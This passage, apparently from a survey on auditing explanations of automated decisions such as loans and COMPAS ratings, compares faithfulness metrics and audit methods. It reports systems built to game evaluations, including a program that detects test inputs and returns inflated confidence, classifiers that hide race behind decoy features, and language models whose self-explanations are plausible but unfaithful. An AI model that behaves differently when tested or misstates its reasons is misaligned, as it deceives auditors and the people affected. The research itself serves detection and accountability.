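The dashes mark explanations with no links to remove. Some metrics rejected almost none of the bad explanations in at least one dataset. A high rejection rate can also be misleading, since the metric that swaps in part of another graph rejected 99 per cent of the bad explanations of digits and molecules, but also 35 to 93 per cent of the good ones.

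The coloured graphs show why the metrics fail. If the explanation is the green node, removing everything else leaves no red or blue nodes. Blue nodes still don't outnumber red ones, so the prediction stays the same and the explanation looks sufficient. Removing links doesn't affect the prediction because only the number of nodes matters. Removing the green node changes the output because the network has nothing left to read, so the explanation also looks necessary.

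The new test, the Extension Sufficiency Test, keeps the explanation and randomly removes parts of the rest of the graph. It rejects the explanation if the prediction changes for any of the resulting graphs. It still missed about half the bad explanations of coloured graphs, probably because removing parts of a graph rarely overturns a large majority of one colour. For one network on that dataset, the rejection rate rose to about 65 per cent with more attempts, while the other metrics either didn't improve or levelled off at around 17 per cent.

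A graph with parts removed may look so unlike the training data that the model's prediction changes for that reason alone. Azzolin and colleagues accept the resulting false alarms in order to miss fewer bad explanations. The test also can't detect padding. One normally trained network presented entire texts as its explanations, and the test rejected none of them. Measuring uniqueness would have exposed the problem.

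Irrelevant explanations also arose without any intent to mislead, when Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks normally with settings that favoured short explanations. One network classified 99 per cent of the coloured graphs correctly while highlighting green and violet nodes. Another classified 82.5 per cent of the texts correctly while highlighting punctuation and words like "the". But this was far from universal. On the digits, the new test rejected over 99 per cent of the explanations from a network that highlighted the background, but only 2 per cent from one that highlighted the digit.

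Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency measure should detect the green node without any altered graphs. Every graph contains a green node, so the sufficiency of "contains a green node" would fall to chance, as with "has a name". The new test needs a classifier that the auditor can run, but it can also detect an irrelevant detail that happens to match the decisions.

### Showing the classifier only the stated reason

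The first metric in the table, which removes everything outside the explanation, is the graph version of masked-input sufficiency. This test could distinguish an explanation that cites the branch office from one that cites the postcode. If the auditor deleted everything except the branch, a classifier that uses only postcodes would have no information it could use.

However, a shortened input such as "like acting is great" is unlike the reviews the classifier learned from, so the classifier's response may be arbitrary. If its confidence falls, the words may have been insufficient, or the input may have been too strange. In one of Hsia and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that saw only a random tenth of the words in each film review still had an average confidence of 65 per cent in its original rating.

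Hsia and colleagues also showed that scores can rise without any improvement in the explanations. Their program detected the shortened inputs used in testing and returned whatever confidence gave the best score. It passed normal reviews to the original classifier, so predictions and explanations for those reviews stayed nearly the same. Confidence from the highlighted words alone rose from an average of 86 per cent to 100 per cent, while confidence with those words removed fell from 78 per cent to under 2 per cent, which made the highlights look essential.

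Even randomly chosen words could score highly this way. Hsia and colleagues added the gain in confidence from seeing only the highlighted words to the loss from removing them, a total that can't exceed 1. Random words scored 0.77 with the program's help, while LIME, the best real method, scored 0.37 without it. The experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, but the weakness is in the test, because any classifier that can recognise a test input can respond to it differently.

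The ROAR benchmark retrains the classifier on shortened inputs so that such inputs resemble its training data. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained classifier is no longer the one that needed explaining. Jethani and colleagues add that retraining can teach the classifier the code in a label-encoding explanation.

Comparisons between real cases avoid unnatural inputs altogether, but they can't separate two facts that always occur together.

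### Comparing highlighted words with random ones

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) propose comparing an explanation with random ones of the same length. Both then suffer from the same unnatural shortening, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the words. They first measure how much of the prediction a set of words R preserves:

retention = ( s(x^R) − s(∅) ) / ( s(x) − s(∅) )

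Here s(x) is the classifier's score for its original decision, s(x^R) is the score from only the words in R, and s(∅) is the score for an empty input. In their example, a classifier gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is therefore 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If these words beat 46 of 50 random selections, their win rate is 92 per cent. Random words would be expected to win 50 per cent of the time, so 50 per cent is the baseline, as chance agreement is for consistency.

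The result can depend heavily on what happens to the other words. Besides deleting them, Basu and Chakraborty tried replacing them with passages from other texts. For one Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86 per cent with deletion and 43 per cent with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, it was about 77 per cent with either method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both figures and treating any gap between them as uncertainty about the result.

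One study tested seven language models on four English tasks, with two ways of choosing which words to highlight. With deletion, the highlighted words did worse than random words in 18 of the 56 combinations. Most of these 18 win rates were close to chance, and only two were below 40 per cent. Win rates were also almost uncorrelated with how well the highlighted words matched the ones people would pick.

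### Reasons that language models write themselves

A language model can classify a loan application and then write a reason in its own words. Two such reasons will rarely match exactly, so nearly every explanation would be unique, and it may be unclear whether a reason applies to another applicant. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) avoids both problems by having models name their top three factors from a fixed list. The test keeps one factor, removes the other information that can be changed, and records how often the answer stays the same. It also checks whether each factor is necessary. The models' rankings agreed only partly with the measured effects, and the three factors they named weren't reliably the three strongest.

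*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention, and finds explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues likewise report that the features driving an answer often differ from those the explanation emphasises.

Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to rate films from reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", and to list every word it had relied on. Each review was followed by a sentence that either ended it or told the reader to swap the adjectives. In more than 70 per cent of cases, the model listed the adjective that actually described the film but not the sentence needed to identify that adjective. A reader of the explanation would wrongly conclude that the adjective alone determined the rating.

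*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same input on different runs, and that removing a comma can change the answer. Asking for an explanation may also influence the decision. Suppose a model denies an application in 90 per cent of runs. Two runs agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, so even an explanation that repeated the entire application would have a consistency of only 0.82 for that case. If the explanation states the decision, consistency can be 1, but that tells the auditor nothing about the reasons.

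In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics for free-text explanations on pairs containing one faithful and one unfaithful explanation. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they made two altered versions of a language model, the first with the information that she is a researcher and the second that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so "She is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. The benchmark counts how often a metric gives the faithful explanation the higher score, as a good metric should.

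One benchmark tested seven metrics on fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning questions. One of the metrics inserts a random word into the question and marks the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Another checks whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics with a continuous score did better than pass-or-fail metrics, which may be partly because a pass-or-fail metric often gives both explanations in a pair the same mark, and the benchmark counts a tie as a failure.

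The main experiments used models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. For these experiments, the researchers constructed explanations to match the altered facts. The benchmark also depends on the models having used those facts. If a model instead answered from what it had learned earlier, neither explanation would be faithful.

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) apply sufficiency to free-text explanations in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*. They ask whether an explanation has enough information to account for the model's output on other inputs that could have had the same explanation. They prove that if the output can vary among those inputs, the explanation can be sufficient under one mix of inputs and insufficient under another. Sufficiency in an audit depends on the mix of applicants in the same way.

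An evaluation therefore has to specify which inputs it covers. For free text, Nguyen and colleagues let the model supply them, in a test called self-consistent sufficiency:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Given only the explanation, the same model writes other inputs that could have led to it.
3. The model answers these new inputs.
4. The evaluator compares the answers with the original one. The more they differ, the less sufficient the explanation.

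This should favour the model, because it generates the inputs itself, but its explanations were still generally insufficient. The test doesn't need a list of suspected biases, unlike tests that plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. But a good score would only show that the explanation fits the inputs the model generated, which may not resemble real loan applicants.

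The scores correlated only weakly with model size and accuracy. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between model size and success on a different test. In that test, a model has to edit an input just enough to change its own prediction, and it succeeds if the prediction changes. The two results are compatible, because an edit that changes the prediction shows that the edited words mattered, while sufficiency requires the stated reason to be enough to produce the answer.

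## Comparing the provider's explanations with rival ones

An auditor can write other explanations for the same decisions and check whether they fit better than the provider's. This comparison helps because no fixed threshold separates honest explanations from evasive ones. If explanations that mention race fit much better than the provider's, the provider has left out race or something correlated with it.

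### How the comparison works

The auditor can compare the provider's explanations with a rival set in four steps:

1. Keep the cases and decisions the same throughout.
2. Pick a feature that the provider's explanations leave out, and write a new explanation for each case that may use it.
3. Compute consistency, sufficiency, uniqueness and the share justified for both sets.
4. Compare the gain in sufficiency with the changes in the other scores.

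In the example of eight loan applications, the bank gave each applicant one reason about income or debt. The next table compares these reasons with two rival sets. As before, each case counts as a match for itself.

| Explanations | Consistency | Sufficiency | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's reasons | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Best reasons from income, debt or both | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 | 0 |

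Explaining every decision by postcode raises sufficiency from 0.75 to 1 and lowers uniqueness from 0.25 to 0. The bank couldn't have reached a sufficiency of 1 by choosing its reasons more carefully, because no single fact about income or debt has a local sufficiency above 0.75 for any of the eight applicants.

The middle row shows why rival explanations should have the same length limit as the provider's. Reasons that can combine income and debt, such as "low income and high debt", raise sufficiency to 0.875 without using any new feature. An auditor who compared two-fact rivals with the bank's one-fact reasons could mistake this gain for evidence of a hidden feature.

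The auditor needs only the facts and decisions to build rival explanations. Zhou and Joachims point out that auditors could therefore compare several candidate explanations even if the provider gave none.

### Letting the justifications mention race

Zhou and Joachims tried this comparison on their four simulated classifiers. They reran the defensive procedure, with up to three features and the option of giving no explanation, but added race to the six permitted fields. Consistency was 1 throughout.

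| Classifier | Share justified, no race | With race | Sufficiency, no race | With race | Uniqueness, no race | With race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.6% | 95.3% | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.042 | 0.076 |
| Racist | 88.3% | 99.4% | 0.617 | 0.923 | 0.048 | 0.064 |
| Oracle | 91.7% | 95.3% | 0.668 | 0.681 | 0.039 | 0.075 |
| Random | 83.5% | 89.4% | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.051 | 0.086 |

Sufficiency rose by 0.305 for the racist classifier and by no more than 0.016 for the others. On a scale from 0 per cent for chance agreement (about 0.506) to 100 per cent for a perfect score, the racist classifier's justifications rose from 23 to 84 per cent and the original classifier's from 33 to 37 per cent. The number of people for whom the provider could not defend the racist classifier's rating fell from 144 to seven.

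Uniqueness rose for all four classifiers, so narrower justifications may account for part of the gains. But it rose least for the racist classifier, by 0.017 compared with about 0.035 for the others, so narrower justifications can't explain most of that classifier's gain.

The racist classifier scored below 1, probably because its cut-off split a racial group. If it ranked Black defendants first, roughly one in eight of them would have received a low-risk rating that no recorded fact explains.

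Zhou and Joachims describe such contrasts as the clearest sign of a malicious system in their experiments. But this classifier was easy to detect because it used only race. They didn't test one that used race in, say, a tenth of its decisions, where the gain would presumably be much smaller.

### Why a small gain is ambiguous

The oracle gained 0.013 without using race, because reoffending rates in these records differ by race. The original classifier's gain of 0.016 therefore does not by itself show that race influenced COMPAS's ratings. The difference of 0.003 between the two gains is too small to interpret without margins of error.

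Adding any field also gives the procedure more claims to choose from. The seventh field raises the number of possible claims about each defendant from 41 to 63. This probably explains why the share justified rose by six percentage points even for the random classifier, whose ratings have nothing to do with race.

An auditor who tries many rivals faces the multiple comparisons problem that the simulated provider exploited. In the loan example, there are 70 ways to put four of the eight applicants in the North and four in the South, and two of them match the decisions perfectly. An irrelevant field that splits the applicants evenly therefore has a one in 35 chance of having a sufficiency of 1. If the auditor tried 20 independent fields of this kind, there would be a 44 per cent chance that at least one would fit perfectly.

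### Two controls for lucky rivals

Zhou and Joachims didn't test any protection against rival explanations that do well by chance. The two controls below are suggestions drawn from ordinary statistical practice and aren't an established part of this method.

**Held-out cases.** The auditor can divide the cases at random, use one part to search for the best rival, and score both that rival and the provider's explanations on the other part. If the best of 20 fields raises sufficiency by 0.04 on the first 500 cases but by only 0.01 on the other 500, most of the original gain was probably luck. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly recommends that simple models approximating a classifier be scored on observations not used to fit them.

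The auditor can also shuffle the suspect feature's values at random among the cases and repeat the whole search. Shuffling keeps the number of people with each value but breaks any link with the decisions, so any gain that remains comes from having an extra field to choose from. A feature unrelated to the decisions would beat all of 99 shuffled versions only about 1 per cent of the time. An auditor who tests 20 features should require a stricter result, such as beating all of 399 shuffled versions, which an unrelated feature would do only about 0.25 per cent of the time (5 per cent divided by 20).

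A simple shuffle doesn't show whether a feature adds anything to the permitted facts. Postcode might fit the decisions better than shuffled postcodes do only because people in the North have lower incomes. To check this, the auditor can shuffle postcodes only among people with the same income and debt. In the loan example, this leaves four possible arrangements, including the real one, so a perfect fit has a one in four chance of being luck. Eight cases are too few for this test, and larger datasets can have the same problem if few people share all the permitted facts.

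### Rival lists of feature weights

Lists of feature weights don't clearly apply to a second person, so the auditor needs another way to decide whom to compare. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose comparing each case with those that have similar values for the features its explanation ranks highest. Their method, AXE, has four steps:

1. Take the n features with the largest weights in a case's explanation, ignoring whether the weights are positive or negative.
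2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest on those features alone.
3. Predict the classifier's decision from the decisions these neighbours received.
4. Repeat this for every case and report the share of correct predictions.

Suppose a bank denied an applicant with an income of $31,000 and debts of $9,000. One explanation ranks income first and a rival ranks debt first. With n = 1 and k = 5, the auditor finds these neighbours (the figures are invented):

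| Ranked first | Values for the five neighbours | Their decisions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $29,000, $30,000, $32,000, $33,000, $34,000 | deny, deny, deny, deny, approve | deny (correct) |
| Debt | $8,000, $8,500, $9,000, $9,500, $10,000 | approve, deny, approve, approve, deny | approve (wrong) |

The explanation that ranks income first scores 1 for this applicant, and the rival scores 0.

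AXE resembles sufficiency, but it uses the k most similar people instead of everyone the explanation applies to. It ignores the sign of each feature's importance, so an explanation that wrongly presents late payments as a point in the applicant's favour scores the same as a correct one. The published algorithm also doesn't remove a case from the dataset before looking for its neighbours, so a case can count towards its own prediction. An auditor should leave the case out, as with the estimators for consistency and sufficiency.

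### The three principles behind AXE

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around three principles:

- **Local contextualization:** the best explanation should be able to differ from case to case.
- **Model relativism:** the best explanation should be able to change when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** the score should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs, not on its response to artificial ones.

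The first two principles rule out a common way of scoring explanations of linear models, which is to compare every explanation with the model's own coefficients. Several of these scores depend only on the order and signs of the weights. If the coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive weights, the first larger than the second, gets a perfect score in every case. It would also get a perfect score if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, where the second feature has almost no effect, or 0.99 and 0.98, where the two features have nearly equal effects.

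The third principle is a response to metrics that alter inputs. One of these, PGI, randomly changes the features an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. A larger change in output gives the explanation a better score. PGU does the same with the lowest-ranked features, except that a smaller change is better.

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that returns yes whenever the first of two features is positive. The data form four equal clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), the cases with the closest values of the first feature all received a yes, so AXE scores an explanation that names this feature at about 1. Only about half of the cases with the closest values of the second feature received a yes, so an explanation that names that feature scores about 0.5. PGI scores both explanations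 at zero if its changes are too small to make the first feature negative. Larger changes give the two explanations different scores, but they also create cases in the gaps between clusters, where there is hardly any real data.

The third principle also has a drawback. Because AXE doesn't use altered applications, it would give the branch office and the postcode the same score in the earlier example where the two always matched.

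### What the 100 per cent detection rate covers

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on classifiers from *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) that decide real cases by a protected feature but make LIME or SHAP attribute the decision to a harmless decoy feature. One favoured men for loans, and others favoured white people in criminal-justice data. The ten altered classifiers covered three datasets, two target methods and either one or two decoys.

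Rawal and colleagues then wrote explanations by hand, each naming a single feature as important. A metric passed if the explanation naming the protected feature scored higher on average than those naming a decoy. The researchers did not require that explanation to outscore those naming any other feature, but their published scores allow this stricter comparison.

| Metric | Protected feature beats decoys | Protected feature beats decoys and the average for other features |
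|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

AXE's lead is larger under the stricter test. On the COMPAS data, for example, PGI passed the original test for both classifiers designed to fool LIME, but it scored the other features more than ten times as high as race. AXE gave the protected feature a score between 0.955 and 1, at least 0.17 more than the next-best group of explanations.

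The decoys' correlation with the protected feature matters because AXE rewards any feature that predicts the decisions. On the COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets, the decoys had zero correlation with race. On the German Credit dataset, the decoy was an existing feature, the loan payment rate as a share of income. The published scores therefore show that AXE can distinguish the protected feature from mostly unrelated ones, but not how well it would distinguish race from a close stand-in, such as a postcode in a segregated city.

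Even the decoys with no correlation scored between 0.73 and 0.77, although Rawal and colleagues expect uninformative explanations to score near 0.5. Part of the difference could arise because a case is included in the vote on its own prediction. An auditor should find the baseline by scoring a shuffled feature instead of assuming that 0.7 is good.

The test also had no honest classifiers, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The 100 per cent figure means that AXE ranked the right feature above the decoys for ten classifiers that relied on one protected feature, when that feature was already among the candidates. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report the same ten results in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* and conclude that AXE can determine when a model uses protected attributes, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

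### How much choice an honest-looking provider has

A provider may be able to get a convenient explanation just by trying several standard methods, without a specially altered classifier. In one example from Rawal and colleagues, four methods explained a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP gave body mass index a negative weight, while LIME and Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one. The fourth method, based on gradients, put most weight on a measure of family history. Using four features and five neighbours, AXE scored SHAP at 1.0, Integrated Gradients at 0.8, LIME at 0.6 and the gradient method at 0.4. With so few neighbours, these scores are weak grounds for choosing between the methods.

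Such disagreements are common. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They also compared six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for at least some defendants. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either resolved such conflicts with arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

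A provider can also choose between explanations from a single method. Hinns and colleagues used a random search method to generate counterfactuals for US census records. One version could change any feature, while the other could not change sex, relationship or marital status. The restricted version needed fewer changes on average in 25 of 100 matched comparisons with different random seeds. An auditor's rival counterfactual that reveals a protected feature can therefore need more changes than the one that hides it.

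In another of their examples, the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided those three features. The auditor reran the stated procedure and found nothing wrong in the first ten cases. In eight of the first 100 cases, however, the provider's choice was worse than the best available counterfactual. At that rate, a random sample of ten would miss the problem about 43 per cent of the time.

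### Equally accurate models

The provider can also choose among models. A Rashomon set is all the models whose error rate is within a small margin of the best one. Two models in the set can decide the same case differently. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a loan that one model denies and an equally accurate one would approve. When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, exactly one of them is wrong, so if each is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, they can disagree in at most 20 per cent.

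Actual disagreement may be much lower than the limit. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied more than 17,500 prison releases in Catalonia. They found many models that had similar accuracy but weighted the prisoners' characteristics differently. These models agreed on individual predictions substantially more often than they would in the worst case.

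Because of this agreement, fewer people receive a decision that depends on an arbitrary choice of model, but an auditor can also learn less from the decisions about which model the provider used. If two models make the same decisions in every case, any set of explanations has the same consistency, sufficiency and AXE score for both. AXE therefore can't meet the aim of model relativism when models differ only in how they reach their decisions.

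*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that models with nearly identical accuracy can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. A provider could train several such models and deploy the one whose explanations look most innocent. *X Hacking* (2024) warns that some defensible models can reverse a feature's reported importance.

Such a provider's explanation might still be faithful, since the innocent-looking reasons could accurately describe the model it deployed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions against treating conflicting feature weights as conclusive evidence that two models work differently, because the weights come from post-hoc methods that may themselves be wrong.

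Combining several models can reduce the conflict. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that explanations agreed more when each came from a group of models instead of a single one. Another approach is to report the range of a feature's importance across all the good models. This would show whether a provider had picked an unusual model, but the range alone doesn't show how the deployed model used the feature.

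### When a feature predicts decisions without being used

A provider accused of using race can reply that a feature may predict decisions without influencing them. The oracle's small gain is one example, but the effect can be much larger. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from the North and 100 from the South, and denies everyone with an unpaid debt on record, which is 60 people in the North and 20 in the South. Explaining every decision by postcode gives a sufficiency of 0.60, compared with chance agreement of 0.52, although the bank never looked at postcodes.

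More cases of the same kind won't settle the dispute, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) shows with a short argument. Let o be everything on record about a case, including the decision, and let z be the hidden mechanism behind it. The records determine p(o), how common each kind of case is. A theory about the mechanism adds q(z | o), how likely each mechanism is given the record. Together they give

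p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

Summing this over all possible mechanisms gives p(o) under every theory, so even an auditor who knew p(o) exactly couldn't use it to choose between theories that differ only about z.

However, the bank can answer the accusation by giving "unpaid debt on record" and "no unpaid debt on record" as its reasons, which the auditor can check against the same 200 cases. Sufficiency is then 1, so adding postcode cannot improve the fit. If postcode did improve the fit among people with the same debt record, the bank would have to name another fact that explains the difference.

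Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that this is the real reason, as the branch-office example showed. Similarly, the original COMPAS classifier's small gain doesn't prove that it ignores race, because some of the permitted fields, such as earlier convictions, may already contain much of the same information.

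## What access and rules an audit needs

When two facts always go together, such as postcode and branch office, an auditor can't tell from real decisions which one a bank uses. The auditor has to submit invented applications or run the model, and providers have commercial reasons to refuse both.

### Five levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most. Each level includes the ones above it.

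| Access to | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One's own decision and reason | whether the reason is true of oneself | whether it fits anyone else's decision |
| Pooled facts, decisions and reasons | the three scores, the fit of rival explanations, approval rates by group | which of two coinciding facts the classifier uses |
| Queries of the auditor's choice | the effect of changing one fact and nothing else | whether the answers come from the model that decides real cases |
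| The model itself | how the model decides any case, without the provider's help | how the provider arrived at this model |
| Training data, source code and explanation procedure | whether the provider followed its stated procedure | whether another reasonable procedure would have given other reasons |

Recipients start at the lowest level of access, where a reason can be true and still reveal almost nothing about the classifier, as in the simulation by Zhou and Joachims. They could learn more by comparing cases, but they may be unable to contact each other, and privacy concerns may keep them from sharing their records.

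A campaign group or regulator can pool users' cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude from their bounds on sample size that a group of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that auditors need more access to the model. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for short rules about a few familiar facts, as the census anchors showed.

An auditor who can submit any application they choose can separate facts that coincide in the recorded cases. In the branch-office example, where everyone in the North banked at Station Road, the auditor could submit an application with a northern postcode and an account at Mill Lane. If the bank uses only one of the two facts, its decision on this application shows which one.

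An auditor who holds the model can run such tests without relying on the provider's answers. Running the model on past applications and comparing its results with the decisions people received would also show whether the bank really used that model. With the source code and training data as well, the auditor can look for a doctored explanation method. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* warns that the provider would still have leeway, because an examiner would struggle to show that a well-performing network design or training setting was the wrong choice. Examining a system built by a large team also takes a lot of staff and money.

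### When truthful explanations save queries

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) worked out how far explanations can reduce the number of queries needed to tell whether a particular feature, such as postcode, ever changes the decision. Two applications that differ only in postcode form a responsive pair if they get different decisions. The classifier is sensitive to postcode if any responsive pair exists.

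The auditor knows what type of classifier the provider uses, chooses each application, and receives a decision and a truthful explanation for each one. A successful auditor always answers "no" if there are no responsive pairs, and answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a share ε of all pairs are responsive.

Without explanations, the auditor can try pairs at random. The probability that n pairs all fail to reveal the sensitivity is at most

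(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn)

so ln(1/δ)/ε pairs are enough. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 pairs, or 600 queries.

For a linear classifier, a single counterfactual can show the relative weights of all the features. The shortest route from an applicant to the boundary between approval and denial runs at right angles to the boundary, so it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose a bank gives income a weight of 3, savings a weight of 4 and postcode a weight of 0, and an applicant falls 25 points short. The closest approved application has 3 more units of income, 4 more units of savings and the same postcode. If postcode had any weight, its value would change too.

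This audit works only if the bank returns the exact closest counterfactual point, even when no real person has those values. Many banks would prefer to suggest changes that applicants can make. Counterfactuals limited to those changes would never change race or age, however much weight they had in the decision.

Anchors offer no such guarantee. Multiplying all of an applicant's values by the same positive number doesn't change the decision of a linear classifier without a constant term. An anchor could truthfully cover only those multiples, and the auditor would learn nothing new from it. In this worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of features, much as it does without explanations. Yadav and colleagues also simulated more typical anchors as boxes of fixed size around each query, and used up to 30 points from each box as extra examples. On census data, the auditor needed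 less than half as many queries with these anchors as without them to estimate the classifier's weights at least as accurately.

A decision tree can explain each decision by the path that led to it. If the suspect feature isn't on that path, the auditor changes the value of a feature that is, so that the next query takes a different branch. The table gives average results over 1,000 runs on trees with a maximum depth of 15.

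| Data and suspect feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries using paths | Queries using random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All three trees test the suspect feature somewhere, so these figures measure how quickly an auditor can find it. Confirming that a tree never tests the feature takes longer, because the auditor has to explore the whole tree. The method also stops as soon as it finds the feature on a path, even though both branches below that point may lead to the same decision. The auditor should therefore look for a responsive pair before accusing anyone.

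### When the explanations may be false

These savings depend on truthful answers. If a provider takes every decision and explanation from a model other than the one being audited, no choice of queries will reveal the substitution. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries.

A provider might instead give correct decisions, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of them, but false explanations. The auditor can check an anchor's precision by drawing n random cases that satisfy it. The probability that the estimate is off by Δ or more is at most

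2e^(−2Δ²n)

Under this bound, an auditor needs about 740 cases to check a single anchor to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. Using random pairs, the auditor could detect a sensitivity of 0.05 with the same confidence after about 60 pairs, or 120 queries. The two tests measure different things, but the comparison explains why the paper advises auditors who expect lies to ignore anchors and test the decisions.

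An auditor needs only one query to check whether a counterfactual gets the opposite decision to the original application. To test whether it is the closest such case, the auditor can sample applications closer to the original. If one of these also gets the opposite decision, the auditor repeats the search within that smaller distance. Sampling may miss a closer case, and for some types of classifier, proving that none exists is computationally hard.

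### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

Providers can object that queries reveal their model. The objection has some merit, because one exact counterfactual reveals the relative weights of a linear classifier. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check LIME explanations while keeping the model's weights secret.

Their system uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a string of characters that the provider computes from its model and publishes. It doesn't reveal the model, but the provider can't later substitute a different model that matches it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone performed a computation on secret data correctly, without revealing anything else about the data. The process has four steps:

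1. The bank commits to its model and to a random number. It either publishes the settings for LIME or commits to those too.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which artificial cases LIME uses, so neither side can pick them.
3. The bank returns a decision, an explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
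4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The proof shows only that the bank's solution is close enough to the best possible one. This takes less time than repeating the regression that LIME uses to find its weights.

In tests with neural networks on three datasets about income and credit, generating a proof for a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes. Checking a proof took at most 0.12 seconds, and the largest proof was about 13 kilobytes. LIME used 300 artificial cases for each explanation, and the networks had only two layers of 16 units. At 1.5 minutes each, proofs for 100,000 applications would take one server about 104 days if it produced them one at a time. Larger models would take longer, because the proof has to cover the model's output for every artificial case.

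LIME may have little to explain when an applicant is far from the cut-off, since all the artificial cases around her could get the same decision. A variant called BorderLIME first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case instead. This increased the average time per proof from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes.

Yadav and colleagues point out that individual customers can't realistically collect enough cases for a consistency check, but a proof works for a single customer. The proof stops the bank from using one model for the decision and another for the explanation, or from rerunning LIME until the result looks good. If every applicant checks against the same commitment, an auditor who later pools their cases also knows that all the decisions came from one model.

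However, the proof doesn't show that the LIME weights are faithful. The bank could run LIME exactly as promised and still get a poor approximation of its model. If the bank keeps the settings secret, the applicant can't judge whether they were sensible. The proof also doesn't rule out that the bank trained its model to give innocuous explanations for biased decisions. That would require another proof, covering how the bank trained the model.

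### Can explanations work between opposed parties?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as a company debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute between a bank and a loan applicant. The applicant needs a correct explanation if she wants to contest the decision or improve her next application. They argue that no single correct explanation exists for a complicated classifier, so the bank can choose whichever plausible one suits it.

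In experiments, the choice of explanations could be wide. On German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant. Two models of diabetes patients made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, yet their SHAP values could differ considerably even in those cases. On breast-cancer data, the SHAP values for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for one trained on random labels.

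Bordt and colleagues also argue that explanations are useless to an auditor who can query the classifier. An auditor needs that access to check whether the explanations have anything to do with the classifier, but can then use it to look for discrimination directly.

*XAudit* shows that one counterfactual can replace hundreds of queries, but it assumes that explanations are truthful. Without that assumption, its advice on anchors matches that of Bordt and colleagues.

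Some explanations can be rejected even when no single explanation is correct. If a bank cites a reason that is equally common among approved and denied applicants, an auditor can reject it without knowing the right one. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods, but say that they can't choose between reasonable ones. Their argument therefore counts strongly against treating a plausible explanation as evidence of good conduct, but less against using explanations to catch a provider whose reasons don't fit its decisions.

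### Fixed methods, recourse and outcome audits

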